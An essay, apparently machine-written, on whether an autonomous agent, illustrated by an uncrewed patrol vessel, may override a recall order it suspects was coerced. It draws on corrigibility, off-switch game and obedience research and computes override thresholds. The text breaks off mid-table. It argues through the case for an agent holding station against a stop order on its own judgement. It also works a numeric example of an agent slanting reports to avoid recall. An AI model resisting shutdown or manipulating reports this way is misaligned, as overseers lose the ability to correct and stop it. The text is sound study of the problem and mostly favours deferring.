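# Why an agent's belief that an order is coerced is a weak basis for disobeying it

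## Coerced orders and the choices an agent has when it receives one

A coerced order is an instruction that a person with real authority gives because of a threat. Soldiers and bank staff have long faced such orders. Autonomous agents now face them too. These are software systems that pursue a task for hours or days with little supervision and can receive new instructions along the way. An agent's principal is the person or body whose orders it has to carry out. The difficulty begins when the agent comes to believe, on its own reading of the evidence, that its principal is acting under threat.

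Suppose an AI agent controls an uncrewed patrol vessel. Its commander, who works ashore, has given it a standing order to stay at the mouth of a strait and report what passes. On the ninth day, the agent receives an order to return to port, and the order carries the correct code. But the commander's voice on the accompanying message sounds strained, she gives no reason for the recall although she usually does, and an hour earlier the vessel picked up some radio traffic in which a stranger mentioned her family. The agent concludes that someone is probably threatening her. Her recall is a stop order, meaning a later order to halt, return or shut down.

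Navies already use uncrewed vessels, though the example supposes one whose software can weigh evidence about its commander. The US Navy deployed an uncrewed surface vessel with a carrier strike group for the first time in October 2026, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). It also plans to buy 30 medium-sized ones, as Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) reported two weeks earlier. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the related problem of what happens to drones when the ship that controls them is lost. That case differs from the example because the drones stop receiving orders, while the patrol vessel still receives orders that it doubts.

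### Four defects an order can have

The recall could be defective in several ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. A coerced order comes from the commander herself, who sends it because of a threat. A forged order comes from somebody else in her name. A mistaken order is one she gives freely but because of her own error, such as misreading a report and thinking the vessel is nearly out of fuel. An order based on deception is also one she gives freely, but she wants the vessel home because a third party has fed her a falsehood, such as a doctored storm warning.

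| Defect | Who sends the order | Where the evidence lies | What happens if the agent asks her to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | The commander | In her situation and behaviour: a threat, strain, a break with habit | She confirms, for as long as the threat lasts |
| Forged | Someone else | In the channel: origin, timing, format, code | She denies it, if the agent reaches her by another route |
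| Mistaken | The commander | In facts the vessel can check, such as its own fuel | She corrects herself once she has the fact |
| Based on deception | The commander | In the source she relied on | She confirms sincerely, until someone exposes the falsehood |

A mistake is the easiest of these to put right, since the vessel can report its fuel level and the commander has every reason to listen. Coercion is much harder because the agent can only infer the commander's state of mind from a distance. Asking her to confirm the order doesn't test that inference, since she will confirm it whether she is under threat or simply wants her vessel back.

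The correct code helps less than it seems to, because it shows only that the sender had it. A commander who is coerced, mistaken or deceived still has the code, and so does a thief who has copied it or a captor who has forced her to hand it over. The code rules out only the crudest forgers, those who never obtained it. Stronger authentication (checking, by a code or digital signature, that an order comes from its stated source) keeps out more forgers but does nothing about coercion, mistakes or deception.

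These defects can overlap. A captor who extracts the code and then sends the recall himself has used coercion to forge an order. If the threat to the commander's family is a bluff, her order is both coerced and based on deception. Research on disobedient machines has concentrated on other cases. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) trace the commands a safe system must refuse to human error, malicious intent or an incomplete understanding of the situation. They do not list threats against the person in command, and when they discuss coercion, they mean a person forcing a machine to do wrong.

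### What the agent can do

The patrol vessel has more choices than obeying or disobeying:

- It can comply, leaving its station and sailing to port.
- It can ask and wait: report its doubt, request confirmation from the commander or another officer, and take no irreversible step in the meantime.
- It can halt safely, which for a ship at sea means ending the patrol and lying somewhere clear of traffic, since simply cutting the engines might cause a collision.
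- It can refuse a new action. If the recall also told it to hand its sensor records to an unknown boat, it could decline that part and still end its patrol.
- It can carry on, holding its station against the order.

An agent overrides a later order when it carries on with the standing order or acts on its own judgement instead, and this is the contested option. An agent that asks a question or halts leaves its commander in control of what happens next. One that refuses to hand over the records denies her something, but she can still stop it. An agent that holds its station against her order no longer lets her decide whether it stops, and if it has misjudged her situation, she has no ordinary way to regain that control.

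Waiting and overriding are less distinct than the list suggests, because the vessel has to do something while it waits. If it keeps patrolling until it receives a confirmation that satisfies it, and no confirmation from a commander it believes to be under threat could satisfy it, then it has overridden the order without saying so. Asking and waiting is a separate option only if the wait has a limit and the agent has decided beforehand what it will do when the limit passes.

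Some disobedience is uncontroversial. Slavkovik and colleagues borrow the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go on a green light while a driver is running the red. The dog should stay put. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists what such an agent must be able to do: hold standing goals, interpret the handler's immediate commands, infer the plan behind them, and deliberate when goals and commands conflict. The patrol vessel appears to fit this scheme, with the standing order as its goal and the recall as the immediate command. But the guide dog has seen a car, its owner would agree with it on learning of the car, and it disobeys by standing still. The patrol vessel has only a theory that its commander is being coerced, and it would disobey by continuing to do what she has told it to stop doing.

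Slavkovik and colleagues would have a machine give its reasons whenever it refuses an order, and then in many cases let the human insist. The human may insist if the danger falls only on the user, or if the machine's objection is ethical or legal, but not if compliance would endanger the surroundings, including other people, who have not consented to the risk. A human who insists must show authorisation and accept liability. This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement between a machine and a person acting freely. It works badly when the agent suspects coercion, because a captor who can force a commander to give an order can also force her to insist on it, show her authorisation and accept liability.

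A ranking of who may instruct whom has the same problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave) and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI wants its models to follow that chain rather than pursue the company's mission of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. A model can use the chain to decide whose order prevails when two people disagree. But the patrol vessel's two orders come from the same person at the same rank, so the chain doesn't help determine whether she gave the later one freely.

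### Corrigibility and the pull of an unfinished task

The usual name for the property that an overriding agent lacks is corrigibility: accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who give them. The term comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They name four conditions as a minimum:

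1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

For the patrol vessel, this means going home when recalled, sending honest reports, repairing a faulty radio receiver and not launching drones that ignore recalls. None of the conditions mentions the state of mind of whoever gives the correction.

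Soares and colleagues thought the property needed deliberate design because a goal, on its own, works against it. An agent that maximises some measure of success will for almost any such measure score higher if it keeps running, and so it has a reason to avoid being stopped. They make this exact in a small model. The agent first acts, then the programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and then the agent acts again. If they press the button, the agent gets its reward for shutting down. The agent may also begin with a manipulative act, which costs something in task performance but makes a press less likely. Write *p* for the chance that no press comes if the agent behaves normally, *δ* for the amount by which manipulation raises that chance, *v* for what the agent achieves if it manipulates and no press comes, *χ* for the cost of manipulating, and *c* for the reward for shutting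 down. Manipulation has the higher expected value whenever

*δ* × (*v* − *c*) > *p* × *χ*.

Suppose an undisturbed patrol is worth 100 to the vessel's agent and a recall 20, and that a recall is as likely as not. Behaving normally is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If the agent sends slanted reports that make the patrol look indispensable, the chance of a recall falls to one in ten, but an undisturbed patrol is worth only 90 because the agent performs worse. Slanting its reports is still the better choice, worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83. This incentive disappears once a recall is worth 77.5 or more, but if the reward for a recall is too high, the agent has a reason to provoke one. In the simple model, the two incentives cancel out if a recall is worth exactly as much as the best undisturbed patrol. Balancing the rewards this way does not make the agent fully corrigible. Carey and Everitt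 (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an agent indifferent to shutdown need not protect the shutdown mechanism or avoid building other agents that resist correction, and they found no algorithm that met all four conditions.

This model does not include coercion, but the same incentive arises if we add it. Suppose the designers tell the vessel to obey every recall except a coerced one. An agent that still values its patrol above a recall can then keep patrolling, without touching the radio or misleading anyone, by finding that the recall was coerced. A perfectly rational agent would not talk itself into a belief, but it could still choose which evidence to collect and when to stop.

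The strength of the pull depends on what else the agent values. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that "survival serves this goal" implies "the agent will resist shutdown" only with further assumptions, because an agent may have many goals, and respect for human preferences may be one of them. This is a fair objection to any claim that all capable agents will resist. But an agent that cares about its commander's wishes could still override the recall for her sake, and to do so it need only believe that the standing order expresses what she really wants.

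Thorstad also makes the demand for shutdown depend on circumstances, because different responses to a shutdown request may be desirable in different situations. An exception for coerced orders would be one way to do this. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience does not allow that exception. They require the system to shut down with certainty when an intervention sets the shutdown request to "stop". In causal models, an intervention sets the request from outside, regardless of what would normally have produced it. Taken literally, the definition therefore covers a stop order obtained by threat.

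They hold that a good outcome requires more than obedience. The human must also be vigilant, asking for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation than stopping it, and the agent must be cautious, ensuring that a shutdown would do no net harm in expectation. They prove that if all three conditions hold, the human is no worse off, in expectation, than under a neutral baseline. The proof allows for unneeded stop orders, because a vigilant human may ask for shutdown too often. A coerced recall of the patrol vessel therefore threatens the guarantee mainly because the caution requirement may fail. If the strait can go unwatched for a week, obeying loses a week's watch. If the people making the threat mean to send a raiding party through the gap, shutdown is itself harmful and the guarantee no longer holds.

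Calling the vessel corrigible therefore does not settle whether it did well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to humans implies the other. A vessel that sails home and lets the raiders in has been corrigible but has done harm. If it stays and turns them back, it does good by disobeying, which it could have done just as easily had the commander been perfectly safe.

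### The question to be answered

Whether a coerced order is legitimate, meaning whether it has any claim on the agent's obedience, is one of two questions that are easily confused here. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, gives a reason to think it is not. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's actual authority rests on what the principal indicates it should do, and that a duty of loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit. A commander under threat may order something that is not to her benefit. But even if a coerced order has no legitimate claim on anyone, much of the dispute about the patrol vessel remains.

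An agent that tries to follow the rule "override coerced orders" will in practice follow the rule "override orders that I judge to be coerced", and the two rules require different actions whenever its judgement is wrong. If the commander recalled her vessel freely, because she had learned of a minefield or wanted to prevent a clash, then an agent that overrides the recall has raised a false alarm and disobeyed a legitimate order in the sincere belief that it was protecting her. The agent would have the same evidence in that case as in a case of real coercion, such as a correct code, a strained voice and a scrap of radio traffic, so whatever policy the designers give the vessel will apply in both. How probable coercion must be before overriding has the higher expected value (the override threshold) depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

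## The case for disobeying an order given under threat

### The argument from authority

The case for the patrol vessel holding its station depends on showing that the commander's recall does not bind it. The usual argument compares orders to promises. The commander creates a new duty for the vessel by telling it to return, much as a man creates a duty for himself by promising to help a friend move house. Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, treats the two acts as exercises of the same kind of power, in which the promiser communicates an intention to bind himself and the commander an intention to bind someone else. If so, whatever stops a promise from binding should also stop an order from binding. According to Saprai (2019), in *Promising Under Duress*, the dominant view is that a coerced promise gives the coercer no right to performance and the victim no new reason to perform.

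Chwang, in *On Coerced Promises*, bases this view on the purpose of promising. People value the practice because it lets them take on obligations by their own choice. Suppose a mugger finds that his victim has no cash and makes her promise, at gunpoint, to post him some tomorrow. He has forced the obligation on her, so the promise lacks the one feature that makes promises worth honouring. Chwang argues that her promise never had any force, rejecting the milder view that it has some force which the wrong of the threat outweighs. The same reasoning applies to orders if a commander is given authority so that she can direct the vessel by her own judgement, since a captor who dictates the recall replaces her judgement with his own.

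The fact that the vessel has threatened nobody does not make the order valid. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, imagines a coercer who tells a woman he will beat her up unless she gives $500 to another man, who takes the money innocently. Once she is safe she asks for it back, and the recipient ought to return it. The coercer left her only one reasonable option and so in effect made her decision, but he had no authority over her money. She had that authority but did not make the decision, so nobody entitled to transfer the money did so. By the same argument, nobody entitled to recall the vessel has recalled it, and the standing order, the last one the commander gave freely, is still in force.

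Treaty law has a rule close to this. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative (*Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*). Contract law gives more mixed support. When Laura Fettig tried to escape a settlement by claiming that her own lawyer had forced it on her, the California judge, Wiley, stated the rule that duress by a third person cannot void a contract if the other party did not know of it. An agent that has noticed the threat cannot use that rule to justify obeying. But Chest of Books' *Duress Does Not Exclude Capacity To Contract* adds that only the person under duress can plead it, and that she may choose whether to void a deed obtained this way. By that analogy, only the commander may disown her recall order, not the vessel. A defender of overriding can reply that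 she cannot do so until the threat ends, and by then the strait has gone unwatched.

### What the agent would have to establish

The argument applies only to orders that really are coerced, and the standard definition of coercion is demanding. Robert Nozick proposed it in 1969, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version. Applied to the patrol vessel, it means that a captor coerces the commander into the recall if and only if:

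1. he aims to keep her from leaving the vessel on station;
2. he communicates a claim to her;
3. the claim indicates that if she leaves the vessel there, he will bring about something that makes doing so less desirable to her than recalling it;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she does not leave the vessel there;
6. part of her reason is to make it less likely that he carries out the threat.

The agent can observe only the fifth of these directly. The scrap of radio traffic is some evidence for the second and third, and the strain in her voice is some evidence for the fourth. The sixth is the hardest to establish, because even a real and credible threat does not make the recall coerced if she had a sufficient reason of her own and acted only on that. For example, she might receive a threat at breakfast and a chart of a new minefield at ten. If she recalls the vessel only because of the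 mines, she has given the order freely despite the threat.

Millum adds two further conditions that a threat must meet to invalidate a decision. It must be strong enough that the commander could not reasonably be expected to resist it, and it must be illegitimate. Suppose the radio traffic came from an admiral's office and amounted to "bring it home or lose your command". That threat might control her decision completely, but the recall is valid if the admiral has the right to remove her.

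Sometimes the vessel should carry out even an invalid order. In Millum's example, someone threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. She explains this to a tattoo artist and asks him to go ahead. Her consent is invalid, but he does no wrong by tattooing her, since he cannot otherwise stop the beating and she prefers the tattoo. Millum's test is whether going ahead would be a reasonable joint decision for the two of them. If sailing home means losing a few days' watch but keeps the commander's family alive, obeying passes that test.

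Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, would go further and count some requests of this kind as valid. In one case, a bully will smash the victim's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to do it. Given a threat that neither can remove, she sincerely wants the teapot smashed. In another, the bully will break her glasses unless she *asks* a stranger to pinch her. Once she has asked, the glasses are safe, and she doesn't want the stranger to do it. The order recalling the patrol vessel could be either kind of request, and its wording would be the same in both cases. If the captor will release the sender's family only when the vessel leaves the strait, she wants it to leave, and an agent that overrides the recall for her sake defeats her wish. If he will release them as soon as she sends the message, she may hope that the vessel stays.

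Not every order given under threat is one the captor wanted. *Contrastive Consent and Third Party Coercion* (2024) observes that a man under threat who agrees to pay a bodyguard may well have given valid consent, even though he would not otherwise have hired one. A threatened commander might likewise recall her vessel to help guard the harbour where her family lives. Philosophers disagree about how far such cases extend. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent given under a third party's threat is valid if the person receiving it has left the victim every option he has a duty to offer her, and no option he has a duty to withhold because it would reduce her autonomy. Thomas Hobbes held more broadly that fear does not invalidate a covenant.

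A stop order also differs from a promise. If a promise is void, the promiser owes nothing. A recall both imposes a duty to sail home and withdraws the commander's permission to patrol. Suppose a patient tells her surgeon to stop because her husband has threatened her. Her refusal is coerced, but the surgeon would hardly be entitled to operate based on her earlier consent. The argument from authority therefore supports refusing a new demand, such as one to hand sensor records to an unknown boat, better than it supports continuing the patrol.

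### The deterrence argument

A second argument is that disobeying coerced orders would discourage future threats. Coercion is a strategic interaction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a would-be coercer has less to gain from threatening someone he knows will not yield. If an agent obeys every recall its commander sends, the easiest way to defeat the vessel is to threaten the commander ashore, since nobody then has to find the vessel or board it at sea.

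Suppose an empty strait is worth 100 to a smuggling gang, and the effort and risk of threatening a commander's family to make her recall the vessel guarding it amount to 30 on the same scale. The threat is worth making if the chance that the vessel obeys is above 30%. If the vessel always obeys, the gang expects a net gain of 70. If the vessel is known to override coerced recalls four times in five, the gang expects 0.2 × 100 − 30, a net loss of 10, and has no reason to threaten her family. This deterrence benefits a commander who is never threatened, so an agent that considers only the order it has received will overlook it.

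Chwang uses similar reasoning against making exceptions. If society enforced coerced promises whenever the victim would otherwise suffer something worse, coercers would make worse threats until they qualified. Likewise, if a vessel overrode coerced recalls except when lives were at risk, the gang would learn to threaten lives.

This is a good argument for having a policy of resistance, but it gives weaker support to an agent that acts on its own suspicions. The gang has to know the policy before it decides whether to make a threat. Once it has made one, holding station cannot deter that threat, and the commander's family may be harmed for the sake of deterring others. The vessel must also recognise coercion often enough to make a threat not worth the gang's risk. A gang that knows the vessel listens for strain in the commander's voice can make her re-record the message until she sounds calm.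 A rival who wants the vessel kept at sea can also exploit the policy by faking signs of a threat, so that the agent disregards a genuine recall.

### A robot that infers what its owner wants

Both arguments so far require that someone has threatened the principal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a mathematical case for disobedience that requires only that the principal sometimes makes mistakes. It starts with the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

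Milli and colleagues model a human supervising a robot, by which they mean any autonomous system. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot then chooses what to do. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows the preferences that define it. The robot has to learn them from her orders, which may be wrong. The reward for an action is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much she cares about it, and *θ* is the list of those weights. A rational human always orders the best action. A "noisily rational" one orders better actions more often, with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is the action's value and *β* measures how erratic she is. To keep the analysis simple, nothing done at one step affects the next.

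They compare two kinds of robot. A blindly obedient robot always carries out the latest order. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate *θ* and then takes the action that is best according to its estimate. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the reward it expects from its own choice minus the reward it would expect from obeying:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

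The difference is zero whenever the robot obeys, so the robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

By Theorem 1, the best possible robot acts on the average of all the preferences the human might have, weighted by how probable each is given her orders. The average is enough because the reward is a weighted sum, so the expected reward of any action depends only on the expected weights. This robot's advantage is never negative, meaning it cannot expect to do worse than an obedient robot, because obeying is always one of its options and it picks the one with the highest expected reward.

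Theorem 2 covers any inferring robot whose estimate eventually settles on the truth. The robot's advantage approaches the largest possible, which is the gap between perfect orders and the ones the human gives. Once the robot knows what she wants, it always takes the best action and disobeys only when her orders are wrong. Its mistakes before then stop mattering, because their probability shrinks towards zero and the rewards are bounded. Its rate of obedience therefore settles at the share of her orders that are right. An erratic human leaves the robot more to gain in the long run but also slows its learning.

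The optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational (Theorem 3). If she never errs, every order so far, including the latest, was best under her true preferences, so the robot can do no better than obey. For the converse, suppose the optimal robot always obeys. Its advantage is then always zero. But its advantage also approaches the largest possible advantage (Theorem 2), so the largest possible advantage must be zero, and her orders leave nothing to improve. This half of the proof requires that the robot did not rule out her true preferences at the start and that she gives orders in the same way throughout.

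### Nine orders against one

A small example shows how strong the result is. A principal chooses between two actions, A and B, and orders the better one 80% of the time. The agent begins with no view about which is better and treats her errors as independent. Each order for A is four times as likely if A is better (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by four, and each order for B divides them by four. After nine orders for A and one for B, the odds that A is better are

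4⁹ ÷ 4 = 4⁸ = 65,536 to 1.

The agent should ignore the order for B. Three orders would have been enough to decide this, since after two for A and one for B the odds still favour A by four to one. If the better action is worth 1 and the other 0, an obedient agent averages 0.8 per step, while an inferring agent approaches 1. The inferring agent's advantage approaches 0.2 and its rate of obedience approaches 80%, as Theorem 2 implies.

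Now let A be "hold station" and B "return to port". The commander confirms the patrol each morning, and the recall arrives on the ninth day, after her ninth confirmation. If the agent takes the recall for an ordinary order, the odds in favour of staying are 65,536 to 1. If it is certain that a captor dictated the recall, it no longer counts the order as evidence of what she wants, and the odds rise to 4⁹, or 262,144 to 1. The agent stays whether or not it believes the order was coerced, so an agent that reasons like this will also override a recall from a commander who is safe.

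Coerced orders also differ from the random slips in the model because they may not be independent, since a captor who can force the commander to send one recall can force ten. An agent that counted them all as independent evidence would then have nine orders for A and ten for B, and would sail home believing the odds were four to one in favor of B. To resist the captor, it would first have to identify the coerced orders and exclude them, which raises all the same difficulties of judging the commander's situation from a distance.

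Milli and colleagues ultimately want a robot that decides intelligently when to obey. Until then, they want robots to err on the side of obedience, because a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong, and a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about disobeys too often.

The nine-to-one result also depends on the model's assumptions that the preferences in *θ* never change and that the robot sees the current state of the world, so the human never knows anything about the situation that the robot does not. Each order is therefore one more piece of evidence about the same fixed preferences, and the tenth counts for no more than the first. The commander may have issued a recall because she changed her mind or learned of a minefield, but the agent can only treat it as a mistake, even if circumstances have changed and her nine earlier orders are out of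 date.

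## The case for obeying: later orders carry newer information

The case for obeying starts from the claim that the recall deserves more weight than any one of the commander's nine confirmations, though the nine-to-one calculation counts them equally. When she recalled the vessel, she knew about the patrol, which she had confirmed that morning. She also knew what had happened since then, which her morning order could not have taken into account.

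### How a later order differs from an earlier one

To add this to the example, suppose the nine earlier orders prove that A (holding station) was the better action up to the last confirmation. Let *c* be the probability that circumstances have changed since then, so that B (returning to port) is now better. The commander still orders the wrong action 20% of the time. She might order B because circumstances have changed and she has judged them correctly, which has probability 0.8*c*. Or nothing has changed and she has made a mistake, which has probability 0.2(1 − *c*). The agent should follow the order for B if

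0.8*c* > 0.2(1 − *c*), which simplifies to *c* > 0.2.

The agent should therefore obey once the chance of a change exceeds the commander's error rate. Ninety earlier confirmations would make no difference, because they are evidence about the situation before the change. The rule holds for any error rate below one half. If the commander gets one order in fifty wrong, the agent should obey her once the chance of a change passes 2%.

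A 20% chance of an important change within a few hours may be too high for a quiet strait, and if so, the agent should stay even by this calculation. But a 20% error rate is probably too high as well, since commanders seldom recall a ship by mistake. The agent can also ask the commander to confirm the order. If the commander repeats the recall, and a second mistake would be independent of the first, the chance of a change need only exceed 1 in 17, or about 6%, to justify obeying. Allowing for changed circumstances also does the agent little harm if nothing has changed. Milli and colleagues found something similar when they added irrelevant features to a robot's model of human preferences. The robot became more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

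The US Navy has a procedure of this kind for conflicting orders. Under the regulation in *Manner Of Addressing Officers*, an enlisted sailor who receives an order that cancels or changes another superior's order must immediately report the conflict to whoever gave the last order. If that superior insists, the sailor obeys and then informs the superior who gave the original order. The report helps because the second superior may not know about the first order. The patrol vessel's commander gave both orders herself, so she needs a reminder even less.

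Military law does not always favour the later order, however. *United States v. Hill*, a US military case, repeats an earlier ruling that prosecutors cannot charge a subordinate with disobedience for choosing one of two conflicting orders when obeying both was impossible. According to the Department of the Navy's *United States Navy Regulations* (1990), when a naval commander puts an officer in charge of a task force, that order outlasts the commander's death or disability until the commander's successor or a higher authority revokes it. A defender of overriding might argue that capture is equivalent to incapacity, so the standing order to patrol also outlasts the commander's capture. But because a successor or higher authority can still revoke the order, the analogy gives the vessel a reason to contact the next officer in line rather than settle the matter itself.

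### The off-switch game

The recency argument assumes that the commander's orders follow what she knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed more generally why an agent that cares only about its principal's good should let her stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action and wants to do whatever is best for a human. The action has some value to her, *U*, which she knows and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options:

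- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. The outcome is worth *U*.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. If she allows the action, the outcome is worth *U*, and if she switches the robot off, it is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action if *U* is zero or more and otherwise switches the robot off. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the benefit of every good action and avoids the harm of every bad one. Theorem 1 states that waiting is never worse than the robot's other options if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

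Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }.

The value of waiting is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions and the expected harm from bad ones. Waiting avoids the harm if the robot would otherwise have acted, and preserves the gain if it would otherwise have switched itself off.

Suppose the patrol vessel can return to port, which is worth 0, or stay on station, which is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, perhaps because of a minefield. If the vessel ignores its commander and stays, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it defers to a free and informed commander, she recalls it only when staying is worth −20, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Deferring to her judgement adds 4, which is the expected harm she prevents.

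Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who receives free information can ignore it and choose as before, so if they interpret it correctly, they should not expect it to hurt them. In the off-switch game, the information is the human's choice, from which the robot learns whether the action is good or bad. The robot should therefore wait even if it is already highly confident that the action is good.

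The argument fails if the human's choice is unrelated to the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of lightning, which might switch a robot off just as a person would. If lightning recalled the vessel half the time at random, accepting those recalls would be worth 2, compared with 4 for ignoring them. Whether the argument applies to the patrol vessel therefore depends largely on how closely a coerced recall resembles lightning.

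Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain what the action is worth. Waiting is then optimal if and only if the human is rational, because she can't tell the robot anything new and might make a mistake. The robot's reason to defer therefore weakens as its uncertainty shrinks. But a robot can know exactly what the human wants and still be uncertain what the action is worth, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, she may know a fact that it doesn't. The vessel, for example, could understand its commander's aims perfectly and not know about the minefield.

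### When the principal makes mistakes

Some people should not be given access to an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child a big red off button would be irresponsible, because the car's task is already clear and the toddler could hardly recognise a fault, let alone respond to one sensibly.

To cover cases between the toddler and the perfectly rational adult, they model the human as noisily rational, as Milli and colleagues do. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where *β* again measures how erratic she is, and she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If *β* is 10, the vessel's commander wrongly recalls 27% of good patrols and wrongly permits 12% of bad ones. Deferring to her is still worth about 5.4, compared with 4 for ignoring her. If *β* is 20, the error rates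 rise to 38% and 27%, and deferring is worth only 3.9. The vessel should therefore keep deferring to her even if she makes a good many mistakes.

Theorem 2 gives a formula for the case where the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

Δ = *σ*² × E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how quickly the probability that the human allows the action rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on the action's value, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

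Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot any belief and the human any pattern of error. In their model, the robot does better to act alone than to defer if the expected gain from good actions that the human would wrongly block exceeds the expected harm from bad actions that she would rightly stop. Even if a commander who recalls every bad patrol also recalled almost half of the good ones by mistake, the vessel would still do better to defer to her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. They instead model a person who has trouble telling similar options apart, and a robot that learns her preferences from her choices. They still find that the robot will leave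 its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the action only from the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned, that a robot with another source of the same information might disable its switch, investigate, and only then decide whether to act. The patrol vessel has other sources, including its sensors and the radio, so it might decide to hold station until it has found out more about the threat. Its commander could not then stop it while it investigated.

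### How likely coercion must be

The robot in the off-switch game chooses before the human does, but the patrol vessel chooses after receiving its recall, so the vessel has to work out what staying is worth given that recall. If the commander is free and informed, she sent the recall because staying is worth −20. If she is under threat and would have sent it whatever the patrol was worth, the recall carries no information about the patrol, and staying is still worth 4 on average.

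Let *k* be the probability that she is coerced, given all the vessel's evidence, including the recall itself. Returning to port is worth 0, so the vessel should override the recall only if

4*k* > 20(1 − *k*), or *k* > 20/24 = 5/6.

A vessel that is 80% sure its commander is under threat should therefore still go home, because staying has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Write *L* for the loss from overriding a free order and *G* for the gain from overriding a coerced one. Overriding has the higher expected value if *kG* exceeds (1 − *k*)*L*, so the override threshold is

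*k* = *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the agent should override when coercion is more likely than not. The patrol vessel's threshold is higher because the harm from a bad patrol is much greater than the value of an average one. A vessel guarding against an invasion might have a much lower threshold, since *G* would be far larger. Whether an agent could justifiably be sure enough to meet its threshold depends on how rare real threats are and how good its evidence is.

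The commander's own mistakes also lower the threshold. If she recalls every bad patrol and one in ten good ones when she is free, good patrols account for 8 of every 28 free recalls. Staying after a free recall then loses 11.4 on average instead of 20, and the threshold falls to 74%.

### Whether a coerced order carries information

The threshold of 5/6 rests on the assumption that a coerced recall reveals nothing about the patrol. But a smuggling gang has little reason to risk threatening the commander unless the vessel is in its way, so the threat may be evidence that staying is valuable. If coercers intervene only when staying is worth +10, then *G* rises from 4 to 10, and the threshold falls to 20/30, or 2/3.

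A threat against the commander doesn't always mean that the patrol is valuable. A rival service might threaten the commander because it wants the vessel for its own operations. A gang might be mistaken about what the vessel can see. The threshold of 2/3 therefore depends on the assumption that whatever the coercer wants to stop is worth continuing.

The order may also be evidence of what the commander wants, since she may know what the captor has threatened, whether he is likely to do it, and what yielding would save. Suppose sailing home spares her family a harm that counts as 2 on the vessel's scale. Overriding a coerced recall then gains only 4 − 2 = 2, and the threshold rises to 20/22, or 91%. If the harm counts as 4 or more, the vessel gains nothing by staying, even if it is certain she is being threatened. She may then sincerely want it to sail home, like the woman who asks for a tattoo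 to avoid a beating.

Her decision to yield may also be evidence that the patrol is harmful. Suppose she refuses half of all threats when the patrol is valuable, because she knows what depends on it, but always gives in when it is harmful. Before any threat, the odds are four to one that staying is worth +10 rather than −20. After a coerced recall, they fall to two to one, because she would have refused half the time if the patrol were valuable. Staying is then worth 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0, so the vessel again gains nothing by overriding the recall.

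| Assumption | Loss *L* | Gain *G* | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coerced recall carries no information | 20 | 4 | 83% |
| As in the first row, but a free commander also recalls one good patrol in ten | 11.4 | 4 | 74% |
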